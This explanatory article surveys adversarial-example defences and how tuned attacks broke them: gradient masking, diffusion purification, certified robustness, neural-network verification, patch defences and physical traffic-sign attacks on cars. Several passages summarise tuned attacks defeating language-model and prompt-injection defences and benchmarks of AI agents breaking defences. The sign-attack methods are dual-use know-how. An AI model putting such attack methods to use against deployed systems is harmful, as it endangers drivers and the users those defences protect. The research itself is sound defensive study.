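- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on its changes succeeds less than 100% of the time.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient search misses.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

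The published results for thermometer encoding showed one of these signs. This defence replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it reportedly kept 80% accuracy against a white-box attack. But adversarial examples transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%, so the white-box attack must have missed many adversarial examples. BPDA reduced accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training alone would have given about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model weaker. The designers had trained the model on examples from their own weak attack, so it hadn't learned to withstand stronger ones.

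Other researchers began to accept a defence as sound if it showed none of the five signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, particularly for defences that inject noise into the network. The signs do not cover every form of masking, so a defence can show none of them and still owe its apparent robustness to a poor gradient.

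### Thirteen defences and their own adaptive tests

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences whose designers tested them with adaptive attacks, which are tuned to the defence, rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and, using existing techniques, found stronger attacks on every one, although almost all had already been tested adaptively. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without refitting it to their own.

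One of the 13, called ensemble diversity, shows how much the settings of a search can matter. The defence combines the probabilities from several small networks, which are trained together and rewarded for disagreeing about the wrong classes. Given a picture of a cat, one network might rank "dog" second and another "frog". The designers assumed this would make it harder to find a small change that fools the whole group. On CIFAR-10, they reported 48.4% accuracy with a budget of 0.01, about 2.5 of the 255 brightness increments.

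Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the design that should mask gradients, so they expected ordinary attacks to work. Two of the published results also looked odd. With a budget of 0.02, the ensemble outperformed one of the best adversarially trained models, 30.4% to 27.8%. And the same attack tended to do better from the original image than from a random start, although a random start usually helps.

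They suspected that the attacks had stopped too early. The designers had tried many attacks, but three were nearly identical and ran for only ten steps, each moving a pixel by a tenth of the budget. A pixel that starts at its original value can reach the edge of the budget in these attacks only if all ten steps go in the same direction.

Tramèr and colleagues kept the designers' code and trained networks and changed only the attack:

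| Change to the attack, added to those above it | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Designers' settings | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps instead of 10 | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Repeats of that attack | 0% |

The other attack starts from a heavily distorted, misclassified image and works back towards the original, as label-only attacks do. But longer steps alone had removed almost half of the reported accuracy, with no extra computing.

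Better settings would not have been enough against another of the 13, a detector from a paper called *The Odds are Odd*. It adds random noise to an input and rejects the input if the classifier's raw scores change too much. For the predicted class $y$ and another class $i$, it measures

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[z_i(x+\eta)-z_y(x+\eta)\big]+\big[z_y(x)-z_i(x)\big]$$

where $z$ is a raw score and $\eta$ is the noise. The first part is large if noise often changes the classifier's answer, and the second part is large if the classifier is very confident. The sum has to be small to get past the detector.

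An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just past the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the answer, so the first part detects it. Projected gradient descent continues until the classifier is unusually confident, which raises the second part. The designers tried an adaptive attack that combined projected gradient descent with averaging over the noise. This lowers the first part but not the second, and most of these attacks failed.

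Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a perturbation that gave the attacked image the same raw scores as an unaltered image from another class. The attacked image then looks as normal to the detector as the unaltered one does. Every attack fooled the classifier. The designers had reported a detection rate of 71.4%, but the simpler version of the detector caught 17% of the new attacks, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

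The next table gives three more cases. All the figures are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | Reported accuracy under attack | After a better-tuned attack | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Removed calculations that spoiled the gradient, then used a margin loss |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Averaged over 20,000 random changes to the image |
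| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Included the defence's own processing in the attack |

The error-correcting defence combines many yes-or-no classifiers. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy against attacks with a budget of 0.5, and took the overall fall in accuracy as evidence that they had not masked the gradient. But that budget lets an attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could really be that accurate.

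K-Winners-Take-All is designed to destroy the gradient. It keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network, which makes the output jump when the input changes slightly. Mixup inference blends the input with other images and averages the answers. The model it was meant to protect already had 42.5% accuracy under attack without it, and the defence added at most 1.4 percentage points.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen does not show how many defences would fail in general. They also allow that some of the techniques might help in another form. But they reported every defence they had selected, and they contacted the designers of each one. The designers of one defence did not reply, and the rest agreed that the attacks worked.

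### Diffusion models and language models

Repairing the image before classifying it became popular again with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced a defence called DiffPure. It adds random noise to the input to swamp the attacker's perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove both before an ordinary classifier labels the image. With a budget of 8/255, DiffPure reportedly kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a version of AutoAttack that the designers had adapted to it.

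The defence has two of the properties that had misled earlier evaluators. It is random, drawing new noise both when it corrupts the image and when it cleans it. It also makes dozens of passes through a large network, and storing everything needed to compute the exact gradient takes more memory than most graphics processors have. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), Lee and Kim compared attacks on such defences and found plain projected gradient descent more effective than AutoAttack. Later that year, *DiffAttack* reported an attack designed for diffusion models that reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%.

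*ADBM* (2024) describes a simpler attack that gave nearly the same result. To fit the full gradient computation in memory, the attack saves only some of the intermediate results and recalculates the others when needed, which takes longer. It also averages over many draws of the noise and runs for many steps. On 512 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure kept 45.83% accuracy under this attack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites the original 70.64% as an example of a figure that later testing showed to be too high.

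DiffPure lost about a third of its reported accuracy but did not collapse as distillation had. An undefended network would classify almost no images correctly under such attacks. The two lower figures come from different methods and differ by less than the sampling error on 512 images, so they may be close to the true value, although a better attack could still lower them. A robust accuracy of about 46% is well below the roughly 67% of the two adversarially trained networks in Pan and colleagues' tests, whereas DiffPure's original figure was slightly higher than both.

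Defences for language models have a similar record. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned attacks to 12 of these defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most, although most of the defences were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero.

### Can AI agents do the tuning?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences. A year later, the search program by Yao and colleagues automated part of the work, but it could choose only from components its designers had supplied. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can read files and write and run code, isn't limited to a supplied set of components.

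*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents can do this work. The researchers searched ten years of preprints and selected 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code no longer ran, often because it needed outdated software or lacked instructions. They got the defences from 46 papers working, some in more than one version, which gave them 51 real implementations. They added 24 simplified implementations of published ideas, written to be easy to read, from a Google course on testing defences.

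The agent receives the defence's code, a working example of how to run it, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It has to return versions of the images altered within that budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its normal accuracy. This is a fairly lenient standard, since a model that falls from 90% to 44% would count as broken even though it still classifies many images correctly.

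General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the researchers built an agent that works in four stages. It first gets the defended model to accept an image and return probabilities, then makes the whole calculation differentiable so that it has a gradient. Next it tries a one-step attack to check that the gradient is useful, and finally it runs a many-step attack.

In the first round of tests, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the real defences. It completed the first step for 31 of the 51, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. It failed on more defences at the first step, getting old research code to run in the required form, than at any other. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

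The published version of the paper, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), includes newer models:

| Attacker | 51 real defences | 24 simplified defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% broken | 75% broken |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% broken | 79% broken |
| Best ensemble of agents | 37% broken | 87% broken |

The two individual models did almost equally well on the simplified defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real ones. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in handling untidy code, which has little to do with adversarial attacks. Some of it does come from the attacks, though. In the first round, no agent ever found the right fix when its gradient pointed in a useless direction.

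Some of the 51 defences already had published breaks, which an agent might have seen in training. This probably made little difference in the first round, because agents did not do much better even when the researchers gave them the paper that described the attack. The researchers caution that a successful attack in the benchmark does not conclusively show that a defence fails, since they may have run some defences with poor settings or in simplified form.

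Nobody appears to have published a score for a 2026 model. The project's public results table, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes nothing newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rise from 13% to 30% between two models suggests that current agents would score above 37%. In related work on language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents improved on existing attack algorithms, mostly by recombining and tuning them.

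An attempt in the first round cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so designers can easily afford to run an agent against their own defence before they publish it. They would learn much less from a failed attack than from a successful one, since the agent may have failed only because it couldn't run the code.

### Defences that lost little

Some defences have kept most of their reported accuracy under attacks tuned to them. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims of two of the nine ICLR papers, both of which used adversarial training. One of these models kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031. The other kept only 15% with about half that budget, but its designers had claimed just 16% after running a strong attack themselves. The five highly ranked networks that Yao and colleagues tested also used adversarial training, and lost almost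 none of their reported accuracy.

There is some similar evidence from language models. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports tests of ten defences for AI agents that read documents or web pages in which an attacker may have hidden instructions. Many of the defences failed much more often against attacks tuned to them than against fixed attacks. Some still gave real protection, especially those that work at the level of the whole system.

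Published results probably make defences as a group look worse than they are. Researchers who want to demonstrate a new attack have reason to choose targets they expect to break, and a failed attack is harder to publish. But knowing this is little help in choosing a defence, because most of the broken ones had also passed peer review with good results. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, since an attacker needs only one that does.

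The defences that survived in the ICLR study left the attacker a usable gradient, and strong attacks on them ran properly but still failed on many images. Such a failure is better evidence of robustness than the failure of an attack that could not run properly. This is also a reason to be careful about adding a second defence to an adversarially trained model. Thermometer encoding and k-Winners-Take-All both left the combined model weaker than adversarial training alone, although the weak attacks used to test them made it look stronger.

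## Which protections hold however the attack is tuned?

Most of the defences that kept their reported accuracy under tuned attacks relied on adversarial training. Nobody has proved that networks trained this way are robust, so a better attack could still lower their accuracy. Certified robustness comes with a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit alters the network's answer, however the attack is tuned. But networks with such proofs usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

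### Training against the worst permitted change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\,L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training images. The inner maximum is the attacker's usual search, and the outer minimum is the defender's search for parameters that keep the loss low under the worst permitted change. In practice, the training program attacks each batch of images with projected gradient descent, adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, and attacks the adjusted network in the next round.

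Adversarial training tries to minimize a network's highest loss over all permitted changes to an input. A network that fully achieved this would have a low loss for every permitted change, however the attacker found it, whereas gradient masking only makes harmful changes harder to find. But nobody can compute the highest loss exactly, so training uses the changes that projected gradient descent finds. If that search often missed changes with much higher loss, a better-tuned attack would find them later.

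Mądry and colleagues checked for such peaks by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks they found were far apart, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them. They conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better, though they could not rule out isolated higher peaks. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried, and Athalye and colleagues later measured a similar figure for the method.

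An ordinary training update takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack adds ten more of each, so it takes roughly 11 times as much computing. The network also has to be larger. Mądry and colleagues found that withstanding strong attacks takes much more capacity than classifying unaltered images.

RobustBench, the public ranking that uses AutoAttack, shows the method's progress on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. It restricts entry to keep out defences that only spoil the gradient. According to the project's description, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, it also accepts results from adaptive attacks in case designers fit their defences too closely to AutoAttack.

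An older copy of the ranking, in *Initial Query* on Nicholas Carlini's website, lists a 2019 network with 59.53% robust accuracy. CodeSOTA's *robustbench-cifar10-linf*, copied in April 2026, lists a 2021 network with 66.11% and a 2023 network with 71.07%. It includes nothing newer, but Pan and colleagues measured 73.71% on the highest-ranked model in their 2025 tests. The gains between these four networks shrink from 6.6 points to 5.0 and then 2.6, even though the 2021 and 2023 networks have 70 layers and the 2019 network has 28. The best of the four still fails on more than a quarter of the images under changes that a person would hardly notice.

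Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The 2019 network classifies 89.69% of them correctly, while the normally trained network in the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues reached 95.3%. The error rate roughly doubles, from about 5% to about 10%. A likely reason is that adversarial training stops a network from relying on the useful but non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

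### What a proof adds to a test

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network provably classifies correctly under every permitted change. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy, which is too low if the proof method is weak, and accuracy under attack, which is too high if the attack is weak. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) therefore reports both certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for its networks.

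An exact proof method can always determine whether a harmful change exists, given enough time. A conservative method is faster but sometimes fails to certify a safe image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, noted that neither kind had scaled to networks large enough for ImageNet. They overcame this limit by changing the classifier.

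### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier $f$ into a steadier classifier $g$. To label an image, $g$ makes many copies of it, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs $f$ on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ gives the same answer for every altered image within a straight-line distance of

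$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability that $f$ gives the top class for a noisy copy, and $p_B$ is the probability that it gives the runner-up. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 0.9 into 1.28 and 0.1 into −1.28. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, $p_A$ is 0.9 and $p_B$ is 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

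The case of two classes shows why this works. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and the attacker's change shifts the whole cloud. The defender knows only that $f$ labels 90% of the original cloud correctly, so the proof must allow for the worst classifier that fits this fact. That classifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift, 1.28 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. A shift of 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations, so it moves the centre onto the boundary and leaves half the copies on each side. After any smaller shift, the correct class still has a majority.

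The proof assumes nothing else about $f$, so $f$ can be a network of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the two probabilities alone cannot justify a larger radius.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate them from samples and allow for sampling error. If $f$ gives the same label to all of 1,000 noisy copies, the defender can say with 99.9% confidence that the true probability is at least 99.3%. With noise of 0.5, this limits the radius to about 1.2, and 100,000 copies would raise the limit only to about 1.9. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and a large radius requires a lot of computing for every image.

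Cohen and colleagues reported these results for ImageNet:

| Radius | Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture, so accuracy falls. A radius of 1.0 lets the attacker change one pixel value by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each. This is a small change to a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. Spread evenly over all of them, a radius of 0.5 allows a change of about a third of a brightness level per value, and a radius of 3.0 allows about two levels, compared with eight under the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

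With bell-curve noise that is equally strong in every direction, the method can only certify predictions within a straight-line distance of the input. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes with other kinds of noise, and several negative results about the method.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation can prove robustness for the network itself, without adding noise. It starts with the range of values each input may take and calculates, layer by layer, the range every later number can take. If the correct class has the highest score throughout the final ranges, no permitted change to the input can alter the answer.

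For example, a tiny network might have two inputs, $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.3$, and a budget of 0.1, so the first input can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and the second from 0.2 to 0.4. Its one layer has two neurons, $a$ and $b$. Each neuron calculates a sum and replaces it with zero if it is negative, a step called ReLU. The correct class wins if its lead over the other class stays above zero.

| Quantity | Formula | Lowest | Highest |
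|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron $a$ | $x_1-x_2$ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Neuron $b$ before ReLU | $x_1+x_2-0.8$ | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Neuron $b$ after ReLU | the same, but at least 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Lead of the correct class | $a-b+0.1$ | −0.1 | 0.6 |

The lowest lead is negative, so these intervals cannot rule out a wrong answer. But a lead of −0.1 can never occur, because $a$ is lowest only when $x_1=0.5$ and $b$ is highest only when $x_1=0.7$.

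Linear bound propagation avoids this mistake by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Neuron $a$ is always positive, so it equals $x_1-x_2$. ReLU puts a bend in the formula for neuron $b$, but over this range $b$ never rises above the straight line $0.75(x_1+x_2-0.7)$. Substituting both into the lead gives

$$\text{lead}\;\ge\;0.25x_1-1.75x_2+0.625$$

This is lowest at $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=0.4$, where it equals 0.05. The lead is always positive, so the proof succeeds.

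The exact minimum is 0.1. A program can find it by splitting the inputs into those that make the sum in neuron $b$ negative and those that make it positive, since the network is linear in each case. This splitting is called branch and bound. In a larger network, 30 undecided neurons could produce more than a billion combinations, so a good program first tightens its bounds and then splits as few neurons as possible.

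### What verification tools could handle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of a yearly contest between programs that verify neural networks. Eleven teams submitted tools, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the contest, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

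The problems varied a great deal in difficulty:

| Network | Changes to rule out | Result of α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters | Changes to between one pixel and the whole image | 18 of 18 proved |
| Two small transformers for CIFAR-10 | Up to 1/255 per pixel | 123 of 200 proved, 77 undecided |
| Simplified object detector | Small changes that make it miss the object | 66 of 72 proved, 6 undecided |
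| Three traffic-sign classifiers | Per-pixel budgets from 1 to 15 brightness levels | None of 45 proved, 36 counterexamples, 9 undecided |

The number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, since each transformer had fewer than 80,000. No tool in the contest proved a single case for the traffic-sign classifiers, which their designers had simplified to save computing power.

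These counts do not measure how robust typical networks are, because the proposers chose which problems to include. For the transformers, they removed images whose robustness was easy to prove and images with known adversarial examples. One other tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the set has almost no known counterexamples, so it is a poor test of whether those proofs are correct.

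Networks trained specifically to be easy to certify give a better idea of the cost. For one set of problems, Konstantin Kaulen trained several CIFAR-10 networks this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Budget | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
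| 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 8/255, the better of the two networks has a certified accuracy of about 35%, less than half the robust accuracy of the highest-ranked adversarially trained model. It also misclassifies 43% of unaltered images, an error rate too high for all but a few products, even with a proof of robustness.

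At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but it may not be less robust. If every undecided image were safe, its robust accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the narrower network. More computation or a better program could determine which network is more robust without changing either one.

The reliability of a certificate also depends on the software that produced it. Ladner and colleagues list eight competition tools that gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. An unfinished tool did so 955 times, the fourth-placed tool 94 times and the winner once. Rounding is another problem, because a proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, while a computer running the network rounds at every step. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require tools to write out each proof so that another program can check it.

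### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the distance, direction, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft, and the speed of its own aircraft, to advise a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no action. Its designers calculated the advice for all situations and stored it in a very large table. Engineers then trained 45 small neural networks, each with 300 neurons, to replace an early prototype's table. The networks take up about a thousandth of the space.

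*Reluplex* (2017) describes a program that could check networks of this size, about ten times larger than earlier tools could handle. As *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains, every ReLU neuron adds a choice between two cases, so the number of combinations grows exponentially. Reluplex delays these choices as long as possible, and its developers used it to prove safety properties of the ACAS Xu networks. One is that the network will advise a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

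Researchers still use ten of these properties as a standard test. Checking them on the various networks gives 186 problems, some of which originally took days to solve. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

Each proof covers every combination of readings in a stated range, including any that an attacker might pick, but it does not show that the readings are accurate. If an attacker falsifies the readings so that an aircraft appears to be somewhere else, the network may give the advice that the proof guarantees, but for the wrong situation.

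The proofs also cover only a single piece of advice, while a flight depends on a long series. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whether the networks keep two aircraft apart. They generously assumed that the sensors were perfect, that one aircraft followed all advice immediately, and that the other flew straight at constant speed. They counted it as a collision if the two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude.

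Bak and Tran divided all possible collisions into about 1.27 million groups. From each group, they worked backwards one second at a time to see whether the networks' advice could have led there from a safe starting distance. Rounding the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks kept the number of cases finite. The search usually found a collision within a minute, and the same collision happened when they replayed the flight without rounding. In one case, one aircraft was already moving clear of the other's path when the system turned it back into danger.

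Random simulation would have been a much weaker check. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and 0.07 when their altitudes were converging.

The proof of safety covers the rounded system only when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, a small part of the intended range of 100 to 1,200. It doesn't cover the original system, although a manufacturer could choose to build the rounded version. The tests involved no attack, but they found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

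### Changes outside the budget

A proof does not cover changes that are larger than its budget or of a different kind. A sticker that covers 2% of a 224 by 224 image alters about 1,000 pixels. If it changes each of their colour values by half the full range, the straight-line distance between the original and altered images is about 27, nine times the largest radius in the ImageNet results for randomized smoothing. If dimmer light lowers every colour value by a tenth of the full range, each changes by about 25/255, three times the usual budget of 8/255. Rotating a sign by a few degrees hardly matters to a person, but it can change some pixels along the sign's edges from black to white.

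Adversarial training has the same weakness, as the few-pixel attacks on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks showed.

Researchers can also prove robustness to other kinds of change if they can describe the change mathematically. In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, the budget was a small camera movement, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees, and the networks had to recognise objects in a room despite it. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 cases, but the camera on a moving robot would shake far more than these budgets allow. Another set placed an image generator in front of a network that reads handwritten digits, so that a few numbers controlled how far each digit slanted. Six tools settled all 72 problems, 64 of them with proofs. Those proofs cover only the slanted digits that the generator can produce, which may differ from real handwriting.

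### Certified defences against patches

A different kind of proof suits stickers, because a patch can look like anything but covers only a limited area. PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, masks different parts of the image and compares the classifier's predictions. The masks are large enough, and overlap enough, that at least one hides the whole patch wherever the attacker puts it.

PatchCleanser first runs the classifier once with each mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. If some masks give a minority answer, it adds every second mask to each of those masks in turn and runs the classifier again. It accepts a minority answer only if it stays the same under all the second masks, and otherwise returns the majority answer.

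The proof requires the classifier to label the unaltered image correctly under every pair of masks. The classifier then always gives the right answer when the first mask hides the patch, whatever second mask the program adds. If the first mask leaves part of the patch visible, the classifier may give a wrong answer, but one of the second masks will hide the patch and restore the right one. The check therefore always rejects a wrong minority answer and always accepts a right one. This holds for any pattern on the patch, so the attacker gains nothing by tuning the pattern.

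*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser reached 83.9% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the image. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that PatchCleanser initially certified only 1.7% of German traffic signs with one network and 4.8% with another, against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. Both networks had been trained on complete signs and often misclassified masked ones.

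Training the networks on masked signs raised certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0%, and lowered accuracy on unaltered signs by only 0.6 and 2.4 points. Under digital adversarial patches, the defended networks classified 80.9% and 85.7% of signs correctly. Those patches targeted the undefended network, so a patch tuned to the defence might do more damage, but it could not push accuracy below the certified figure. The certification check took 666 forward passes per image, and the researchers ran it on 2,000 of the 12,630 test images.

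The guarantee no longer holds once the patch exceeds the assumed size. *CertMask* (2025), which describes another masking defence, uses patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image, which are typical sizes for ImageNet. If a road sign fills the image, a patch covering a tenth of the sign is larger than all three.

In a test, the program certifies the unaltered image, but a vehicle in use has only the image from its camera, which may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (2026) therefore also measures round-trip certified accuracy, which counts an image only if every patched version of it would get both the correct label and its own certificate.

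Guaranteeing a warning is easier than guaranteeing a correct label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes a detector whose certified accuracy is only 0.5 to 5.8 percentage points below its ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and German traffic signs, for patches covering about 2% of the image. For nearly every image that the system classifies correctly, a patch of that size therefore cannot cause an error without triggering a warning. But a warning doesn't identify the sign, and an attacker who only wants a vehicle to stop could trigger one.

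## Do tuned attacks work on real roads and commercial cars?

In most of the tests described so far, the attacker gave the network an altered image file. On a road, the attacker can alter only an object, such as a sign, and the car's camera takes the picture. The attacker doesn't choose the distance, the angle or the light.

### What a physical attack has to survive

Printing changes the colours of a pattern, sun and shade change its brightness, and a moving camera adds noise and blur. Distance also removes detail. If a camera records 1,920 pixels across a 50-degree field of view, a sign 75 centimetres wide is about 150 pixels across at 10 metres but only about 50 at 30 metres. Each pixel at 30 metres covers as much of the sign as nine pixels do at 10 metres, so fine speckles blend into a plain colour.

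Difficulties like these led some researchers to conclude in 2017 that physical attacks weren't feasible. Others looked for a single change that works on average over many simulated views. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later used this averaging to break randomised defences, but its original purpose was physical. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, credit it to Anish Athalye and three other researchers, who used it in 2017 to print 3D objects that fooled a classifier from a range of angles. The search is

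$$\min_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(x')),\,y^{*})\big]\quad\text{with}\quad\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\,t(x))\big]<\varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original object, $x'$ is the altered one and $y^{*}$ is the wrong answer the attacker wants. Each $t$ is one simulated change of view, drawn at random from a collection $T$. The function $d$ measures the difference between two images, so the budget limits how different the altered object looks from the original after the change of view.

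Suppose one pattern puts the correct answer 4 points behind at close range, but leaves it 1 and 3 points ahead at two longer distances. Another pattern puts it 1, 1 and 0.5 points behind at the same distances. A search that uses only the close view picks the first pattern, but a search over all three views picks the second, because it puts the correct answer 0.83 points behind on average, compared with 0 for the first.

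A search based on averages can still favor the worse pattern. If the first pattern put the correct answer 8 points behind at close range, it would have the better average but still fail at the other two distances. Morgulis and colleagues use a version of the Carlini-Wagner loss, which stops falling once the wrong answer leads by a set amount.

The attack's success also depends on how realistic the simulated views are. Morgulis and colleagues changed how an earlier method simulated brightness, because it added the same amount to every colour, which is a poor model of outdoor light. They also drew new random views at every step instead of reusing a fixed set. *Beyond Crash* (2026) credits similar preparation for changes in brightness, contrast, scale and blur with helping an attack work on a physical test vehicle.

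The attacker has to make a more visible change. Morgulis and colleagues needed fairly strong perturbations for the attack to survive resizing and printing, so they tried to make the marks look like wear or sun damage.

### The early sign and sticker studies

In the best-known early study, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (released in 2017 and published in 2018), Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few stickers on a stop sign and made a network classify it as a speed limit sign. Morris (2017), in *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self Driving Cars*, reported that the errors persisted at different distances and viewing angles.

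The researchers had trained the target network themselves on a library of sign pictures. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) classifies the attack as white-box. In a Q&A quoted by Morris, the researchers warned that the attack "would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars".

A year later, another team printed full-size signs and filmed them from the position of a car's front camera. The signs fooled a classifier given the video, but the classifier was again a research network, not the car's own. Other researchers have since used lasers and shadows instead of stickers.

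*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test in which a camera in an approaching car filmed a pedestrian. The detector reliably found the person when they held blank paper and missed them when they held a printed patch. The paper also reports how long the person stayed undetected, which matters more to a driver than the share of individual frames in which the detector failed. It acknowledges that nobody can fully control the conditions in an outdoor test.

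### The first test on a commercial car

Morgulis and colleagues, who worked in the car-security unit of the electronics company Harman, wanted to know whether such signs could fool a system already on sale. They couldn't see the car's network or its scores, so they designed speed limit signs using networks they had trained themselves and relied on the signs also fooling the car's network.

They expected fewer than 5% of the signs to transfer, and printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive. So they first showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed them from many positions and tested the photographs on a different network. About 100 did well enough to go further, and the researchers chose the final set by hand.

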